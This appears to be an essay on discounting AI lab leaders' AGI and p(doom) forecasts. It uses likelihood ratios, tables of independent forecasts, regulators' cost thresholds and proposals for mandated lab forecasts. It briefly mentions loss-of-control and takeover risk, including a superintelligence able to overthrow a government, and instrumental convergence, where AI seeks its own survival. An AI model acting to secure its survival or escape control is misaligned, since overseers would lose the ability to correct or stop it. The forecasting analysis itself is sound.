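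Frightening statements from people connected to a lab are not always against their interest. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that in November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He also said the labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their research secrets and model weights from theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, but he had recently joined OpenAI's board, and the company would hardly have chosen that message.

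But Christiano has spent much of his career on alignment and was known for worrying about AI long before he joined the board. He would probably have given a high number even if the danger were moderate. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 seem more realistic for him than 0.5 and 0.1, and would move a listener from 20% to 29%. Even if he is sincere, a listener learns little when he repeats a view he was already known to hold.

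### Why five leaders don't count five times

If five leaders each made the claim, and each statement had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A listener who started at 20% would reach 66%. That would be correct only if the leaders' statements were independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one leader make it doesn't change the probability that another will.

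The five lab leaders' AGI forecasts are far from independent. The leaders look at the same benchmarks and the same trends in computing power, and their staff move between companies and talk to each other. If those trends are misleading, they mislead all five leaders. The leaders also all have an incentive to name early dates. They use different definitions of AGI, so forecasts that sound alike may be five different claims.

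Suppose that, once one leader has spoken, each of the others would agree with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. Each additional statement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.1⁴, or about 2.2, which brings the listener to 35% instead of 66%. If the others would have copied the first leader whether or not the claim was true, the listener stays at 27%. For the same reason, a leader who disagrees with the others deserves more attention than one who agrees.

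### Independent estimates to start from

Several groups publish estimates that a listener could start from. The largest panel is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is demanding because slow progress in a single occupation would be enough to delay AGI.

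The institute's headline date of 2050 is the median forecast assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to meet an easier standard, the median was September 2027. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That is one of the few independent numbers to compare with a lab leader's p(doom), but it is probably too low, because forecasters can't earn points for correctly predicting extinction.

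The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

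Ege Erdil is more sceptical, but he works at Google DeepMind, so he is not an outsider. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view as around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. In the transcript, Erdil says "maybe that's 10-20% likely to happen over the next three years". The summary gives only the top of his range and shortens his deadline by most of a year.

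| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | the same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | second half of 2026 | first general AI system | median Nov 2030 |
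| Metaculus | second half of 2026 | human extinction within five years of AGI | 1% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Nov 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |

A listener's starting probability matters more than anything said by a leader with a stake in the outcome. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a listener who starts at 5% moves to 7%, and one who starts at 50% moves to 60%. A year of confident interviews would leave the two about as far apart as they were.

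A listener also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November forecast was a study of Anthropic by the AI testing organisation METR, which relied on records and interviews that Anthropic supplied. Someone who starts from that forecast and then updates on Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research is partly counting Anthropic's evidence twice. An estimate published before the leader spoke avoids the problem, although it may be out of date within months.

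### What insiders know and outsiders don't

Outside forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median answers were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

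Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in other cases too. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in an earlier exercise had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Domain experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models reached by June 2025, and superforecasters gave them lower probabilities still. In another of the institute's studies, most experts did not expect AI to reach a threshold in biology until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The Metaculus median date for general AI was April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, so it moved more than two years earlier within the year.

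Forecasters who expect fast progress have both overestimated and underestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace their group's scenario had predicted for 2025, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's study three months later.

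People inside the labs have some information that outsiders lack. An outsider who waits for product launches can miss models that a company has been using internally for months. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data from training runs, and researchers who could explain them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

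But employees' impressions can be badly wrong even when their information is good. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research as a whole can speed up by much less, since a researcher can write code 12 times faster and still have to wait for a training run. Even so, a chief executive who keeps hearing "12 times" from staff could easily come to expect AGI too soon. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

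A lab leader therefore deserves the most trust on questions the company has already answered. Suppose a leader says that a fully trained model can do a particular task and will be on sale within weeks. A leader would almost certainly say so if it were true (a probability of 0.9) and would rarely risk it if it were false (0.05), because customers would soon find out. The ratio of those probabilities is 18, which would raise a 20% estimate to 82%. The same leader's date for AGI may deserve a ratio no higher than the 1.5 in the earlier example.

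It is much less clear that insiders know more about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that they fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the theory that advanced AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

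That might be because studying the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them. The survey doesn't show which, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Still, it suggests that a listener shouldn't simply replace a worried insider's number with a calm academic's, because the academic may never have considered the question closely.

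### When a regulator can ignore the discount

A regulator only needs to know whether the probability of harm is high enough to justify a measure's cost. That threshold is the cost divided by the loss the measure would be expected to prevent if the harm were certain to occur. For example, if a measure costs $1 million and would halve a loss of $100 million, it would prevent $50 million of certain harm, so it is worth adopting whenever the probability is above 1/50, or 2%.

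The measure costs 1 and saves an average of 2.5 if the risk is 5%, or 12.5 if it is 25%. A regulator should therefore adopt it whether they accept Amodei's 25% or discount it to 5%, and they don't need to settle whether he is exaggerating. Secure channels for reporting AI incidents, or plans for shutting down a compromised data centre, could well be cheap enough to be worth adopting at either estimate.

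The discount matters a great deal for an expensive measure. If halving the same loss costs 10, perhaps because it requires stopping the training of new models for a long time, the threshold rises to 20%. The regulator who believes the probability is 25% should then act, while the one who believes it is 5% should not.

| | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays if the risk is above | 2% | 20% |
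| Average gain at a 5% risk | +1.5 | −7.5 |
| Average gain at a 25% risk | +11.5 | +2.5 |

In the second case it can be worth paying to learn more. Suppose a regulator thinks the real risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is 15%, which is too low to justify the expensive measure. If an investigation could establish which figure is right, the regulator would adopt the measure only when the risk is 25%. That would happen half the time and gain 2.5 each time, so the investigation is worth up to 1.25, more than the entire cost of the cheap measure. A real investigation would be less conclusive and so worth less, and the danger may arrive before it is finished.

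The debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is an example of both cases. Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at 20% or less. They agreed that either figure is high enough for governments to need a proper plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

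The size of the loss is a judgement about values, and it can matter more than the probability. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold for the expensive measure then falls from 20% to 2%, so the decision is again the same whether the risk is 5% or 25%. A regulator who cares more about the medical advances delayed by a pause would put the cost higher, which would raise the threshold.

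Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for AI much as they plan for wars, without first agreeing on the odds. They suggest that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating most of the work in more than half of AI research. They argue that help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of displacement, but that safety measures should be based on what the models can do, because evidence of harm could come too late.

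RAND's researchers also want forecasts that show how a policy would change the odds, which Hubinger's 10% did not do. They stress that forecasters should be independent of the labs, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of their report, under the researchers' direction.

### What an investor can check

Investors should treat a leader's claims about revenue and spending separately from claims about AGI, because an auditor can check revenue and spending within a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Investors can immediately compare a leader's sales forecast with that record.

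An "annualised" growth rate is itself a forecast that the best recent months will continue. If the 8-fold rate came from three months of data, revenue had actually grown about 1.7-fold. If growth then slowed to a rate of 3-fold a year for the remaining nine months, revenue would grow less than 4-fold over the whole year, which is slower than in 2025.

Fast revenue growth is also only weak evidence about AGI. AI that is very useful to programmers and lawyers could make a company enormously profitable without ever matching people at everything. If a leader says that sales tripled and that AGI is therefore two years away, an investor can verify the sales figure but should put the AGI forecast through the calculation above.

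A leader's statement can also change what an investor will pay for a share. Suppose a share is worth $300 if the AGI claim is true and $100 if it is false. An investor who gives the claim a 20% chance would pay $140, and one whom a leader with a stake in it has moved to 27% would pay $154. But the leader has probably said the same thing many times before, so the market price may already include the extra $14. If so, an investor who pays a further premium after another interview is paying twice for the same information.

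Contracts are often a better guide to what a company expects than interviews are. A company that commits to paying for data centres for ten years, with no right to cancel, must expect a lot of demand for AI. Investors should check who bears the loss if that demand doesn't appear. If the company can cancel, or outside lenders have put up the money, the contract is only slightly better evidence than an interview. Even a binding contract is evidence only that the company expects demand, which is a weaker claim than that it expects AGI.

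Share sales by executives can also be informative, once they are allowed to sell. After a company lists, agreements with its banks usually stop insiders from selling for some months. Officers and directors of listed American companies must report their trades within two business days. A small sale is almost no evidence of what an executive believes, because anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of it. It would be more revealing if a chief executive told the public that AGI was two years away and sold four-fifths of their shares. Continued buying would also be revealing, but about profits rather than safety.

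### Keeping a fair record

A list that counts hits as well as misses can still be skewed by which forecasts it includes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, it had settled five forecasts and counted one hit, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

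Suppose a leader makes 100 forecasts and gets 60 right. If people remember one in four of the misses and one in twenty of the hits, a list of the remembered forecasts will contain ten misses and three hits. Someone reading that list would conclude that the leader is right 23% of the time.

Under a fairer method, researchers would choose their sources before looking at them. They might take every earnings call, published essay and podcast appearance by five named leaders in a given year. They would copy every forecast word for word, including its conditions, and write the resolution criteria before anyone knew the outcome. Two people who did not know the speaker's name could then use a fixed scale to assign probabilities to words such as "may" and "probably", and someone else would grade the forecasts.

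The researchers should also record the same-day forecast from Metaculus or a similar source. A leader who gives 90% to things that everyone expects will get an excellent Brier score without telling anyone anything new. A listener needs to know whether the leader's number improves on the estimate they already had, because if it doesn't, the right likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change.

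How researchers report estimates also matters. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in *AI 2027* in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. They later had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. Publishing the median with an early and a late date avoids the confusion.

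The AI Futures Project's practice of dating its forecasts, explaining its changes and publishing them even when they are embarrassing is worth copying. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An estimate that can move that far in a quarter should always appear with its date.

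Independent forecasters make mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from its panel after an outside critic objected to how it had presented a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements. The 2026 question about AGI has a similar form, and anyone who quotes the 80% should explain that the question asks whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

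Journalists can drop the caveats from a careful estimate within hours. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's doubling estimate but left out its range and its restriction to well-specified tasks.

### What labs could be made to provide

Governments could require the largest labs to publish dated forecasts. An outside body would write perhaps twenty questions a year, and each company would have to give a probability for every one, so leaders couldn't choose only the questions they like. Within two years each company would have forty graded forecasts. That is about enough to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one if the questions are fairly unrelated, so they should cover different subjects, such as power use, security incidents and rivals' test scores. Rivals' scores are especially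 useful because a company can't make its own forecasts about them come true.

Some questions could be conditional. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance if models achieved certain hypothetical test results. A lab could answer similar questions about its own tests. Officials would then know, before a result came in, how worried the company said it would be.

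Labs could give a regulator the forecasts most relevant to catastrophe in confidence, since those forecasts draw on evidence that companies want to keep secret. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest existing model. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say where Anthropic had removed something important. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

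The episode also shows why private estimates are worth having. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that it might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but an official who read only that would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

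Confidential estimates can also be slanted, because customers don't hear them. One remedy would be to publish them after, say, three years, when most of the commercial secrets in them would be stale and people could check the near-term estimates against what happened. The regulator could also collect anonymous estimates from a random sample of senior staff. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and a single company figure would have hidden that disagreement.

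Another option is to require companies to commit to specific actions if a measurement passes a set threshold. People then don't have to agree on a p(doom), but they argue about the measurement instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

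A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a doubling in speed and the measurement has a standard error of 0.4. At a reading of 1.97, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 47%. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes 2 would do nothing at that reading, while one that had promised to act once the chance reached 25% would have acted at about 1.73. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about test difficulty, so a standard error of 0.4 may be too small.

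The main objection is that liability would make leaders hide their real opinions. Making every lab answer the same questions would help a little, because no lab could avoid the risk by staying silent and a high estimate would attract less attention among several others. Legislators could also keep the estimates out of court, much as California does with hospital reviews, but let plaintiffs use the underlying test results and emails.

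That protection might not be enough. Companies could still fear leaks or a future legislature changing the rule, and they might all give the same bland figure. By the arithmetic above, a figure that every company would give whether or not it was worried has a ratio of 1, and a regulator should ignore it. Test results would be harder to make uninformative, particularly if an outside evaluator had seen the originals. If legislators can obtain only one, they should ask for the test results.
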